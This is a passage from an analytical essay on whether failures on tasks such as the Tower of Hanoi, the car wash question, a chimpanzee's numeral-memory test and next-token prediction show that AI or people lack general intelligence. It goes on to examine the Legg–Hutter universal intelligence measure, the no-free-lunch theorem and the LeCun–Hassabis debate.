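The first was that the models ran out of room to write. Each move takes about ten tokens, so 12 disks need around 41,000 tokens and 13 need around 82,000. The limit of 64,000 therefore made success impossible from 13 disks up. But the answer for eight disks takes only about 2,600 tokens, so the limit can't explain why the models failed there. (Lawsen's calculation had assumed that the output grows much faster than this, and Lawsen later acknowledged that the reply contained mistakes.)

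Another possible excuse is that small errors add up. If a model makes each move correctly with probability *p*, it completes *n* moves with probability *p*ⁿ. A model that solves just under 80% of seven-disk puzzles should therefore solve about 60% of eight-disk puzzles, which take about twice as many moves. That decline is too small to explain the near-total failure on its own. The models may also have given up on listing the moves, since some of their answers mentioned how long the list would be and described the method instead.

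Lawsen's second objection, that some of the puzzles had no solution, is correct. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Six or more pairs can never get across in a boat that holds three people, so the models scored zero for not solving puzzles that have no solution. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves.

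The third objection was that the models could solve the Tower of Hanoi but the test demanded the wrong kind of answer. Asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote one in under 5,000 tokens. This shows that they could state the method, though they could have memorised such a program, since many textbooks include one. Apple's test measured whether they could carry out the method without losing track. The study also didn't measure a gap between human and AI ability, because Apple tested no people. Many people would surely make a mistake while writing out 255 moves.

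Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests in July 2025 for *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when the researchers split the puzzle into stages. But once the researchers removed the impossible river crossings, models solved versions with more than 100 pairs. So Apple's Tower of Hanoi result held up fairly well for the models of the time, but its river-crossing result did not.

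In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. Their system, described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length. The system prompted the model for one move at a time and used votes among repeated answers to catch mistakes. Much of the credit belongs to the engineers who divided up the task, but the result shows that such a model can supply every step.

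Newer models also make far fewer errors on long tasks by themselves. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) reports that GPT-4 succeeded half the time on software tasks that would take a skilled person four minutes, while Anthropic's Mythos did so on tasks that would take 16 hours. By August 2026, according to AGI Friday's *Fable Falls On Its Face*, Claude Fable 5 had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous open problem in algebra. So it wasn't a fundamental barrier to reasoning that stopped the models of early 2025 at eight disks.

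### When is a failure a lack of competence?

Firestone's 2020 paper on performance and competence gives a general rule for such disputes. Image-recognition systems of the time had to choose from a fixed list of labels, so they couldn't answer that a pattern looked a bit like a starfish without being one. They would confidently label some meaningless patterns as everyday objects, which seemed to show that they saw nothing the way people do. But when Zhou and Firestone gave people a choice of labels and asked which one a machine had picked, their accuracy was well above chance.

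Firestone concludes that a difference in performance between people and machines shows a difference in competence only if both worked under comparable constraints. Testers can give the machine human limits or give people the machine's limits. If neither is possible, they can give each a version of the task that suits it.

Letter counting fails this condition because people see letters and models don't. The Tower of Hanoi also fails it if a person may use paper and the model may not run code. The ARC-AGI-3 results are similar, since scores jumped once models could keep their earlier reasoning. The car wash question comes much closer to meeting the condition, because Opper gave people and models the same words and the same two options, and if anything the people had less time.

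Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of auxiliary cause that can make a competent model fail. First, the task may demand something beyond the ability being tested, as when a model has to count letters in text it receives as tokens. Second, the model may have too little computation available when it answers, as when it has to answer immediately. Third, one process inside the model may interfere with another that would have produced the correct answer. The car wash error might be an example of this, with a tendency to recommend walking short distances overriding the model's knowledge of car washes.

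Such interference wouldn't count as an excuse under their test, though, because the car wash question tests the ability to let the purpose of a trip override a habit. A model that fails because it follows the habit has some of the relevant knowledge but lacks at least part of that ability.

They also warn against the opposite bias of dismissing a success because the machine achieved it in an unfamiliar way. If the question is whether a model can move the disks from one peg to another, a program that moves them is a valid answer.

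### The case for taking strange errors seriously

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute and one of the researchers behind the scrambled-alphabet study, is less forgiving in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026). People who understand something can usually cope when the question changes slightly. Mitchell's example is a problem about someone picking kiwis over three days, with the irrelevant remark that five of them were smaller than average. Apple researchers found that adding such remarks made models do substantially worse. If a model can solve the problem without the remark but fails with it, it is reasonable to doubt that it understood the original problem the way a pupil would.

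Mitchell also points out that the same problem affects successes. A network that classified skin lesions very accurately relied partly on rulers, which appeared more often in photographs of malignant lesions. Sonar's essay about calories is a similar case. A defender who explains away each failure but accepts each success at face value will overestimate what models can do.

But people who understand also make some such errors. Psychologists have long known that many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know the story is about Noah. So failing to use learned information doesn't by itself distinguish a model from a person. Mitchell's stronger point, which resembles Karpathy's about correlated abilities, is that we can predict a person's mistakes from what else they can and can't do more easily than we can predict a model's.

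Mineault and colleagues make a similar point about the type of failure. They asked leading models of late 2025 for a web application for practising simple chess endgames. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code for a board with movable pieces, but filled it with illegal positions. A novice programmer might struggle with the code but would check that the positions were legal. Such errors cause trouble for anyone who has to rely on a system, because nobody knows where to look for them.

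That concern would remain even if none of the failures came from a lack of ability. Knowing that software could have done a task correctly is little help to an office when the software gets it wrong. But this is a concern about reliability, and an unreliable system can still be generally intelligent, just as many unreliable people are.

### A test for single failures

Mitchell recommends the careful control experiments that psychologists use with babies and animals, and Firestone's rule requires much the same. Together, the cases suggest that a failure is good evidence against a general ability if it persists when testers change the wording and format, provide adequate resources and repeat the question.

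Tests that reword a question should also include versions with a different right answer, as Li and colleagues did. Otherwise a model that always favours the same answer can pass. The car wash failure isn't limited to one wording, since models made the same mistake about tyres.

The test format matters even for a choice between two words. In Wunderlich's test, the open model GPT-OSS-120B recommended driving in one run out of ten. Li and colleagues skipped the written reasoning and measured the probability the model assigned to each word, and "drive" was the more probable word in all six versions of the question. The distance and wording also differed slightly between the tests, but anyone who saw only one result would have wrongly predicted the other.

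Adequate resources means at least the time, memory and writing space that a person would have. In single trials in May 2026 for *The Carwash Test, Part II*, chorrocks found that every GPT model failed the car wash question with thinking switched off, and all except GPT-5.4 passed with it on. The methodology page for *The Carwash Test* defends judging models by their first response because many products use only that response. This is a good reason to test products that way, but the result with thinking on is more informative about ability.

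Repeating the test is the easiest check and the one that people most often skip. GPT-5 is right 70% of the time on the car wash question, so a single trial will show a failure about three times in ten. Ten failures in a row would be strong evidence that a model usually fails, since even a model that was right half the time would fail all ten trials only about once in a thousand sets. In August 2026, AGI Friday reported that Claude Fable 5 still couldn't count the fingers on a drawn hand. A reader tried the same picture at every effort level, and the model counted correctly each time. It failed each time to understand a mathematical joke that it had also failed to understand in the original post, but the reader hadn't understood the joke either.

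For the models of mid-2026, the car wash failure comes closest to passing this test. Li and colleagues found it across many scenarios, asking each question repeatedly and using each model's default reasoning settings. This is good evidence that those models couldn't reliably notice what has to come along on a trip. Concluding that they lacked general intelligence also requires assuming that a generally intelligent being can't have such a blind spot, but more than a quarter of the people in Opper's survey gave the same wrong answer.

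## Tasks on which people lose: a chimpanzee's number memory and next-word prediction

People also fail tasks that other minds find easy. According to the existence claim, one failure of this kind shows that an AI is not generally intelligent. The same rule should apply to people, which would mean that they are not generally intelligent. Almost nobody accepts that, so a defender of the existence claim has to explain why such failures count only against machines.

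If "generally intelligent" just means having the abilities that people have, then people are generally intelligent by definition. But the existence claim then means only that an AI differs from people somewhere, which is less than its defenders usually want to say. Anyone who thinks animals or machines could also have intelligence needs a better definition.

People lose to a pocket calculator at arithmetic, but researchers have made more interesting comparisons with a chimpanzee on memory for numbers and with some small language models on next-word prediction.

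### Ayumu and the nine students

In 2004, researchers at Kyoto University began teaching three chimpanzee mothers and their four-year-old offspring to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. Three years later, *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa) compared two of the chimpanzees with nine university students. Working memory lets us hold information in mind for a few seconds while we use it.

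In each trial, five numerals such as 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9 appeared at random places on the screen. After 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds, white squares covered them, and the player had to touch the squares in ascending order of the hidden numerals. Random guessing would succeed on average once in 120 tries. The shortest display left too little time to look around the screen, so the player had to take in all five numerals at a glance.

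Ayumu, the best of the young chimpanzees, was correct about 79% of the time at 210 milliseconds, and his accuracy hardly changed with the display time. The students got worse as the display time got shorter. At 210 milliseconds, they and Ayumu's mother, Ai, scored between 20% and 40%, according to Roberts and Quillinan's *The Chimp Challenge*. The difference between Ayumu and the students was statistically significant at the two shorter times but not at 650 milliseconds. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than human adults.

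### How much of the gap was practice?

Ayumu had practised far more than the students. He had spent years on similar tasks before the comparison. According to cogsci.nl, which cites the study's supplementary data, his routine was four sessions a day, five or six days a week. In the comparison, each chimpanzee played ten sessions of 50 trials, while each student played one session.

*Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009) reports that two people's accuracy rose to Ayumu's level with practice. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reported in 2010 that two practised students did better than Ayumu. Four people is a tiny sample, but it is enough to show that some human adults can match Ayumu at this task.

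Matsuzawa agrees in his 2021 essay *Primate Memory* that practice helps, but says that no human has ever matched Ayumu's speed and accuracy with nine numerals. In that version, the numerals stay visible until the player touches the first one, and people can usually complete the task if they study the screen for ten to twenty seconds first.

Roberts and Quillinan looked for better human players by putting the task online as a game. About 170 people played around 16,500 trials. The numerals always ran from 1 without gaps, which made the game easier than the original task. Sixty-six players averaged close to Ayumu's score on five numerals at 210 milliseconds, but the researchers had picked them for getting more than 75% of their five-numeral trials right, which makes the result less impressive. With nine numerals at that speed, players succeeded in only 75 of 2,347 attempts, and the best player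 got 18% right. Ayumu reportedly maintains about 80% accuracy with eight numerals.

Practice seems to close the gap between people and the chimpanzee at five numerals, but a large gap probably remains at eight or nine. An experimenter can therefore get a tie or a clear win for the chimpanzee by choosing how many numerals to show.

The choice of memory task matters even more. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, reviewed a range of experiments and put chimpanzee working memory at 2 ± 1 items, roughly the level of a child of four or five, against 7 ± 2 for people. The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own* reports that the best chimpanzees remembered at least four items on a box-searching task. These results and Ayumu's ability to place eight numerals at a glance can't all measure the same capacity, although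 they are all called "working memory".

The best chimpanzee's score is also weak evidence about chimpanzees in general. Ai scored below the students' average, so if the researchers had tested only her, they would have reported a human lead. Society for Science's *Primate memory showdown* quotes the psychologist Elizabeth Brannon, who thought the results showed a similarity between the species "rather than a major difference".

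Even Matsuzawa, who thinks that people really do lose, doesn't conclude that they are less intelligent. He suggests that our ancestors had a memory like Ayumu's and lost it as they acquired language. The evidence for this is thin. He had also suggested that the meanings people attach to numerals get in their way, but Roberts and Quillinan's players did worse with unfamiliar symbols. Whether or not his history is right, he sensibly asks what people have instead of the missing skill, and doesn't judge their other abilities by its absence.

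### Guessing the next word

Language models learn by predicting the next token in a text. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) tested people on the same task in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*. People did worse than the models, which are long obsolete and which hardly anyone would call intelligent.

In the first experiment, 60 people guessed the text of random passages from web pages, one token at a time, seeing the right answer after each guess. They were staff and advisers of the researchers' laboratory or members of a Facebook group, and they earned $30 an hour. On average, they guessed 29% of tokens correctly. GPT-3 guessed 56% correctly, and GPT-Neo-125M, which has about a thousandth as many parameters, did better than every participant.

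Practice helped much less than it had with the numerals. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which takes about five hours, but scored only 26% to 32%. However, five hours is very little practice compared with a model's training.

The players also had to predict tokens, the units the model uses, which are sometimes odd fragments of words. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words. This handicap is the reverse of the one models face when counting letters, because here the text is divided in a way that suits the model. It doesn't explain all of the shrinkage, though, because the whole-word filter also removed many rare names, which models know better than people do.

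A single best guess leaves out most of what a model predicts, since it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The second experiment therefore tried to estimate people's perplexity, which measures how well a predictor's probabilities fit the text. If *h*(*y*) is the probability that the predictor gave to the token that really came next, then

perplexity = 2ᴸ, where *L* is the average of −log₂ *h*(*y*)

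Lower perplexity means better prediction. A predictor that gives the right token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another has *L* = (1 + 3) / 2 = 2 bits and a perplexity of 4, the same as if it guessed at random among four equally likely tokens each time.

Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, but people can say how much likelier one token is than another. Because all the probabilities add up to 1,

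*h*(*y*) = 1 / Σ [*h*(*x*) / *h*(*y*)]

where the sum runs over every token *x* in the vocabulary. The researchers therefore showed 54 people a passage with two possible next tokens, the real one and one generated by the small model GPT-2 small. The players chose one of 11 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, that a given token was the real one, and each answer gave one of the ratios in the sum. To avoid asking about all 50,000 tokens, the researchers sampled about ten alternatives per passage from GPT-2 small. They divided each ratio by the probability that GPT-2 small gave to that alternative, and averaged the results to estimate the full sum.

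People did worse than GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. This result is less reliable than the first. Some players found the scoring hard to understand, and people who are bad at putting numbers on their confidence get a high perplexity even if their hunches about language are good. Shlegeris and colleagues acknowledge these problems and say they have no precise way to measure human perplexity. However, the first experiment didn't ask for probabilities, and people lost in that one too.

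GPT-2 was better than people at predicting text, even though it wrote much less coherently. Shlegeris and colleagues argue that this is possible because a writer needs only one reasonable way to continue, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, including details that no reader would care about. Broad knowledge also helps, and *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that models may have outperformed people partly because they store more of it. The paper also suggests that good next-token predictors may still be poor at planning.

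People did much worse than GPT-Neo-125M at next-token prediction. The reversed existence claim looks absurd here, and the sensible conclusion is that next-token prediction is a specialised skill.

### Buckner's complaint about idealised people

When the students lost to Ayumu, other researchers soon asked whether the test had been fair. The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks scientists are slower to ask this when an animal or a machine loses. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), he calls the underlying bias "anthropofabulation". It combines the assumption that only human-like ways of doing something count with an inflated idea of how well people do it.

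Buckner takes his animal research examples from a review by the primatologist Christophe Boesch. In some comparisons, children sat on the lap of someone they knew, while chimpanzees faced strangers behind Plexiglas. Children worked with members of their own species and with culturally familiar objects, and chimpanzees often had neither advantage. If the children did better, the set-up could explain some of the difference. Buckner argues that researchers overlooked this because they assumed human ability couldn't depend on such supports.

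Buckner finds the same mistake in the complaint that neural networks need far more examples than people do. Human vision takes in about ten to twelve images a second, so an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets 6,000 to 7,200 views of it from different angles, and the brain may replay them many times during sleep. Buckner would count the ten minutes as tens of thousands of examples rather than one. Similarly, an adult who can copy an unfamiliar written character after seeing it once has been practising handwriting since childhood.

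This correction narrows the difference but doesn't remove it, because thousands of views of one toy are much less varied than thousands of different toys. Buckner also mentions that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, played more than 100 million games against itself, while Lee can't have played more than 50,000. To match that number, Lee would have had to replay every game in his head about 2,000 times.

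Millière and Rathkopf complained that researchers explain away AI's successes much more readily than its failures. In *Anthropocentric bias* (2024), they suspect that this bias comes from trying to avoid the opposite error of seeing human qualities in machines that lack them. They quote the philosopher Elliott Sober's remedy for both errors, "empiricism". For tests of ability, this mostly means giving people and AI comparable practice and constraints, much as Firestone recommends.

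The Ayumu case also shows that unfair conditions can favour the animal, since the students hadn't practised the task. Anyone who excuses the students for that reason should be equally suspicious of an AI that does well on puzzles after training on millions of similar ones.

### Is losing to a machine different from losing to a person?

A defender of the existence claim can accept all this and still reject the reversal, by arguing that general intelligence means the ability to learn something new or reason about it. On this view, machines lost on tasks that required that ability, while people lose on tasks that depend on memory span, speed or a large store of facts. A person who can't remember nine numerals can take a photograph, and one who can't multiply quickly can build a calculator, but GPT-3 had no comparable way to solve a grid puzzle whose rule it couldn't find.

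This is a good argument, and it was largely right for the models of 2020 to 2024. It also fits Chollet's view that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. Buckner's reply doesn't refute it, because he deliberately set aside the question of whether neural networks can apply what they learn to very different tasks.

One weakness is that memory isn't easy to separate from intelligence. Read and colleagues cite research that links working memory to fluid intelligence, and a study in which children's working memory at five predicted their school results six years later better than IQ did. A defender of the distinction can answer that Ayumu's skill is a narrow part of working memory. Roberts and Quillinan's results support this. Players who saw nine numerals for 210 milliseconds found the first one about 80% of the time. They could see the numerals but quickly forgot where the rest were.

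Mathematics is a bigger problem for the argument. Claude Fable 5 resolved the Jacobian conjecture, as AGI Friday reported, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Faisal mentions, which Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, settled a question open since 1859. People are now losing at work that was once a standard example of reasoning. The defender might credit speed and knowledge here too, because a model can try more ideas in a day than a mathematician can in months. That is probably part of the explanation, but human mathematicians also rely on what they have read and on having time to try things, and nobody concludes that they aren't reasoning. If enough speed and knowledge can produce such proofs, calling an advantage "only" speed or knowledge no longer shows that intelligence isn't involved.

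GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on nearly all levels of the ARC-AGI-3 games, which are meant to test efficient learning. Its training may have included a lot of relevant practice, so this result doesn't prove that it learns as efficiently as people do in Chollet's sense. Still, the defender can no longer cite these games as something only people can learn.

It is also a double standard to excuse the students who lost to Ayumu because of their short memory, but not excuse earlier models for doing badly on the games. Those models did badly partly because the software discarded their reasoning after every move, so they had to work out the game again each turn.

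### A narrower existence claim

The existence claim is therefore too strong if a single task is enough, because it would also rule out people. A more defensible, narrower version is that an AI lacks some general ability people have if it fails a wide range of tasks that need learning or reasoning and that most people pass under comparable conditions. The early failures on grid puzzles fit this version fairly well, although models had to read the grids as numbers. Ayumu's win over the students doesn't fit, because it involved one narrow task and very unequal practice.

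The narrower claim needs much more evidence than a screenshot of a chatbot's mistake. A critic can no longer use the grid puzzles or the games against the best models of late 2026. Errors like the one about the car wash may be better evidence, because they concern judgment and are hard to blame on memory or speed. The critic would have to show that the newest models still make these errors in many everyday situations, and that people who answer with the same care mostly don't.

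## Averaging over all tasks: the Legg–Hutter measure and the dispute over whether any intelligence is general

Even the narrower existence claim requires someone to decide which wide range of tasks counts. In 2007 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that seems to avoid this decision by averaging over every task that a computer program could set.

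### The measure, symbol by symbol

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter first defined intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, including a person pressing keys. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a numerical reward from 0 to 1.

In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The environment shows the coins and gives a reward if the guess was right. With fair coins, the best plan is to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, a good agent eventually notices and changes its guess. Because the rewards set the goal, the same framework can describe a chess game, an exam or a month of bookkeeping.

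The agent's score is

*Υ* = Σ 2⁻ᴷ × *V*

where the sum runs over every environment that a computer program can produce and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. The environments may involve chance. The symbols mean the following:

- *V* is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- *K* is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment. It depends on the programming language or, more formally, on the reference machine, an idealised computer that runs the programs.
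- 2⁻ᴷ is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of program halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about a thousandth, and one with a 20-bit program about a millionth.
- *Υ*, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight on the basis of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an IQ test shows the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected next number is 10, but the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58. People who choose 10 are using Occam's razor, and agents that do the same score higher under these weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence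 and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low. It does very well in one environment, but the rules of chess take many bits to write down, so that environment has a tiny weight. Legg and Hutter argue that a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off after each observation would score higher, because it earns some reward in many simple environments. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run exactly. AIXI considers every environment consistent with what it has seen, weights them by 2⁻ᴷ and picks the action with the best expected reward.

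On this measure, an agent that earns nothing in an environment whose shortest program is 20 bits long loses at most about a millionth of a point, so that failure hardly affects its score. The measure has no threshold above which an agent counts as generally intelligent, so it doesn't support the claim that general intelligence exists.

Unlike Chollet's definition, the measure does not lower a system's score for what it already knows. Legg and Hutter accept that an impossibly large table of memorised answers could score very highly, since they care only about how well an agent performs.

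As with Chollet's formula, nobody can calculate the score exactly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes it as "only asymptotically computable", which means that a calculation can approach the right value, but we can never tell how close it is. A practical test could generate programs at random, run agents in the resulting environments and weight the results. Legg and Hutter didn't know how people would do on such a test, but they suspected that some learning algorithms might not be far behind, because much of the human brain specialises in processing sensory information.

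### How a change of language reverses a ranking

Suppose that only two environments exist, a maze and a card game, and that two agents can expect these invented rewards:

| | Maze | Card game |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.9 |

One programming language has a built-in command for drawing grids, so the shortest program for the maze is 2 bits long and the one for the card game is 4 bits. The maze therefore has a weight of 1/4 and the card game 1/16. Another language has a built-in command for shuffling, which reverses the lengths and the weights. (Real programs would be much longer.)

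| | Grid language | Card language |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.8 × 1/4 + 0.4 × 1/16 = 0.225 | 0.8 × 1/16 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.150 |
| Agent B | 0.5 × 1/4 + 0.9 × 1/16 = 0.181 | 0.5 × 1/16 + 0.9 × 1/4 = 0.256 |

Agent A is more intelligent in the grid language and agent B in the card language, although neither agent has changed.

Such changes are limited. Adding a translator lets a program written in one language run in another, so switching languages lengthens the shortest program by at most the length of the translator. For most uses of *K*, this makes the choice of language unimportant. But each extra bit halves a weight, so a 100-bit translator, about the length of a twelve-letter word, can change a weight by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

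Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents ranks higher. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the reference machine is simple.

If one agent does at least as well as another in every environment, it scores at least as high whatever the weights. This gives the closing claim some support, because if people had no advantage over an AI in any environment, the AI would match or beat them on every version of the measure. But designers who can no longer find puzzles or games that favor people have searched only a few kinds of environment, which doesn't show that people have no advantage in any. At present people and AI systems each lead on some tasks, so which of them scores higher depends on the weights.

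### Making any agent look brilliant or stupid

Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows how far a badly chosen reference machine can distort the scores. It uses a slightly different version of the measure, in which later rewards count for less and every score lies between 0 and 1.

To make an agent look stupid, they look at its opening move. Suppose it goes left. They define an environment that never gives any reward to an agent that starts by going left, and always gives the full reward to any other agent. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. On that machine, the agent scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. The trick works even against AIXI, which has the top score when the measure uses AIXI's own reference machine.

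A suitable reference machine can also bring any computable agent's score arbitrarily close to the maximum, even if the agent does nothing. The machine puts enough weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as an agent does what the favoured agent would do, but gives no further reward after the first deviation. If agents have a fixed, finite lifetime, some reference machine gives them all the same score.

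Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective", which is striking because Hutter helped to invent it.

Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, and a defender can reply that nobody would use them. But there is no accepted definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to find a natural machine by comparing how easily different machines simulate each other, and proved that his method has no solution. Another idea is to allow only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard machine.

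Short translators don't rule out rigged machines either. One of the rigged machines in Leike and Hutter's proofs can run the standard machine's programs with only about ten extra bits. The translator in the other direction has to describe the favoured agent, so it is short only if that agent is simple, but an agent that does nothing is very simple.

These results are about the worst possible choices of reference machine. They don't show that two ordinary programming languages would rank real AI systems differently, and Legg and Hutter could still be right that the effect is usually small. But we can't use the formula to compare intelligence until someone picks a reference machine, and that choice fixes the weight of every task. A test-maker can therefore make a task count for less without leaving it out, by choosing a language in which its program is long.

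### The no-free-lunch theorem

No way of learning is better than any other if every possible problem is given the same weight, which is another apparently neutral choice. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version of this "no free lunch" theorem in 1997.

For example, suppose a learner sees the first two digits of a three-digit binary sequence and predicts the third. There are eight possible sequences. After 00, the next digit is 0 in one sequence and 1 in another, and the same is true after 01, 10 and 11. Any prediction rule is therefore right for exactly four of the eight. If all eight are equally likely, every rule is right half the time, which is no better than guessing at random.

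The result depends on that condition. Suppose that 000 and 111 each turn up three times as often as any other sequence. A learner that always predicts a repeat of the last digit is then right 8 times out of 12, compared with 4 out of 12 for one that always predicts a change.

The theorem shows that a learner can succeed only by making assumptions about which problems are likely. It therefore doesn't rule out general intelligence in a world where the past is a good guide to the future. Legg and Hutter point out that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, which gives environments unequal weights.

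Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, takes this to mean that an AI can be an AGI only relative to a family of tasks, the probability of each task, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of time, computing and other resources. Majumdar's definition also has nine conditions, such as succeeding on most of the tasks, learning new ones quickly and being well calibrated about its own chances of success.

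The central proof is short. An AI that does well on one task and badly on another can pass if a tester puts all the probability on the first task, but fails if the tester puts it all on the second. If the tester may choose any probabilities, the AI's lowest possible average is its score on its worst task. The same arithmetic applies to the six invented tasks at the start, where people could lead by 50 points or trail by 80.

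Majumdar also argues that AGI is fragile because "arbitrarily small" changes in the probabilities can destroy it. That is an overstatement, because a tiny change is enough only if the AI was already close to the minimum success rate. If an AGI has to succeed on at least 95% of tasks, weighted by probability, and an AI currently succeeds on every task that ever comes up, a tester has to move more than 5% of the probability to a task it can't do before it fails. The definition is still useful because anyone who uses it has to say which task population they mean, and two people who disagree about whether an AI is an AGI may just have different populations in mind.

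### "There is no such thing as general intelligence"

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" in *EP20* of the podcast The Information Bottleneck. He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised. "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion," he said, as quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

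His main example was chess, which people play terribly compared with machines because people can't remember enough possible lines of play. LeCun had made the same argument before, in a talk reported in Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*. He said that the problems we can think of are all "problems we can fathom or imagine". We don't notice the problems we can't imagine, so we think our abilities cover everything.

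Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise somewhat, as the no-free-lunch theorem suggests. But he argued that the brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation, and that such a system could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. As for chess, he found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all, along with science and the 747.

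LeCun answered more fully in a paper with three colleagues, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They deny that they have confused the two ideas, and argue that people are neither universally intelligent nor able to adapt to any computable task. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they don't think is obvious, people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

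They are right that a brain can store only a tiny share of all possible rules. A rule that gives a yes-or-no answer based on 300 yes-or-no facts has to cover 2³⁰⁰ combinations of facts, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most such rules have no description much shorter than the full list of answers, so no brain or computer could store one. Nothing in the physical world is general in this sense, and the argument can't show that people are more specialised than some other possible mind.

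Hassabis's standard, by contrast, is too easy to meet. With unlimited time and memory, a home computer from the 1980s could run any program, including any program that learns. His remark about inventing chess seems closer to what most people mean by general intelligence, which is people's ability to do many things they didn't evolve to do. LeCun's chess example doesn't count against that, because people who lose to a computer have still learned a game that no other animal can play.

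### Speed of adaptation as a replacement for AGI

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence, or SAI. An SAI could learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. The researchers would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks.

They reject the existing definitions. They think definitions based on human abilities aren't really general, and that OpenAI's, which refers to outperforming people at "most economically valuable work", would require testers to keep up with an ever-growing list of jobs. They consider the Legg–Hutter definition infeasible because no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. This last objection fails because the measure is a weighted average, which doesn't require an agent to do well everywhere.

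SAI is close to Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning, as Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge, but they won't call it general and don't want human performance as the benchmark. Chollet's formula also corrects for knowledge and practice, whereas a test of speed alone would give full credit to a model that learns a new puzzle in seconds because it trained on a million similar ones. Such a test makes sense for someone who wants useful machines, but it measures intelligence in Chollet's sense less well.

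SAI would also change what a capability gap means. Failing a task would matter little if the system could learn it quickly, so testers would have to let it practise before drawing any conclusion. Most of the gaps in visual puzzles, trick questions and exams come from tests that don't let the model practise.

The proposal still requires a choice of tasks, because any average speed of learning depends on which tasks go into it. Goldfeder and colleagues include only tasks with "utility", to exclude an infinite number of useless ones. They admit that they haven't defined utility precisely and leave that to others, mentioning economic value and agreement within society as candidates. Two definitions of utility could easily rank the same systems differently, just as the grid language and the card language did.

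Goldfeder and colleagues also predict that specialised systems will outperform general ones. They argue that a system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, and that a system that folds proteins shouldn't also fold laundry. Their best example is AlphaFold, which DeepMind built specifically to predict the shapes of proteins. The energy argument depends on each task needing its own share, but one skill can serve several tasks, as reading does in law and cookery. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have something in common and can hurt when they compete, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

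Results from language models count against one of Goldfeder and colleagues' arguments, that these models' errors grow exponentially as the output gets longer, making long tasks brittle. A small model solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle of more than a million moves once a voting system caught its mistakes, and general-purpose models have since helped to settle famous problems in mathematics. AlphaFold remains a good example of a successful specialist, but we can no longer safely assume that difficult work needs one.

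### The claim that human-level AI is already here

LeCun denied that anyone has general intelligence, but Chen, Belkin and two colleagues (2026) argue that both people and machines have it. Their comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February, concludes that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are generally intelligent (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

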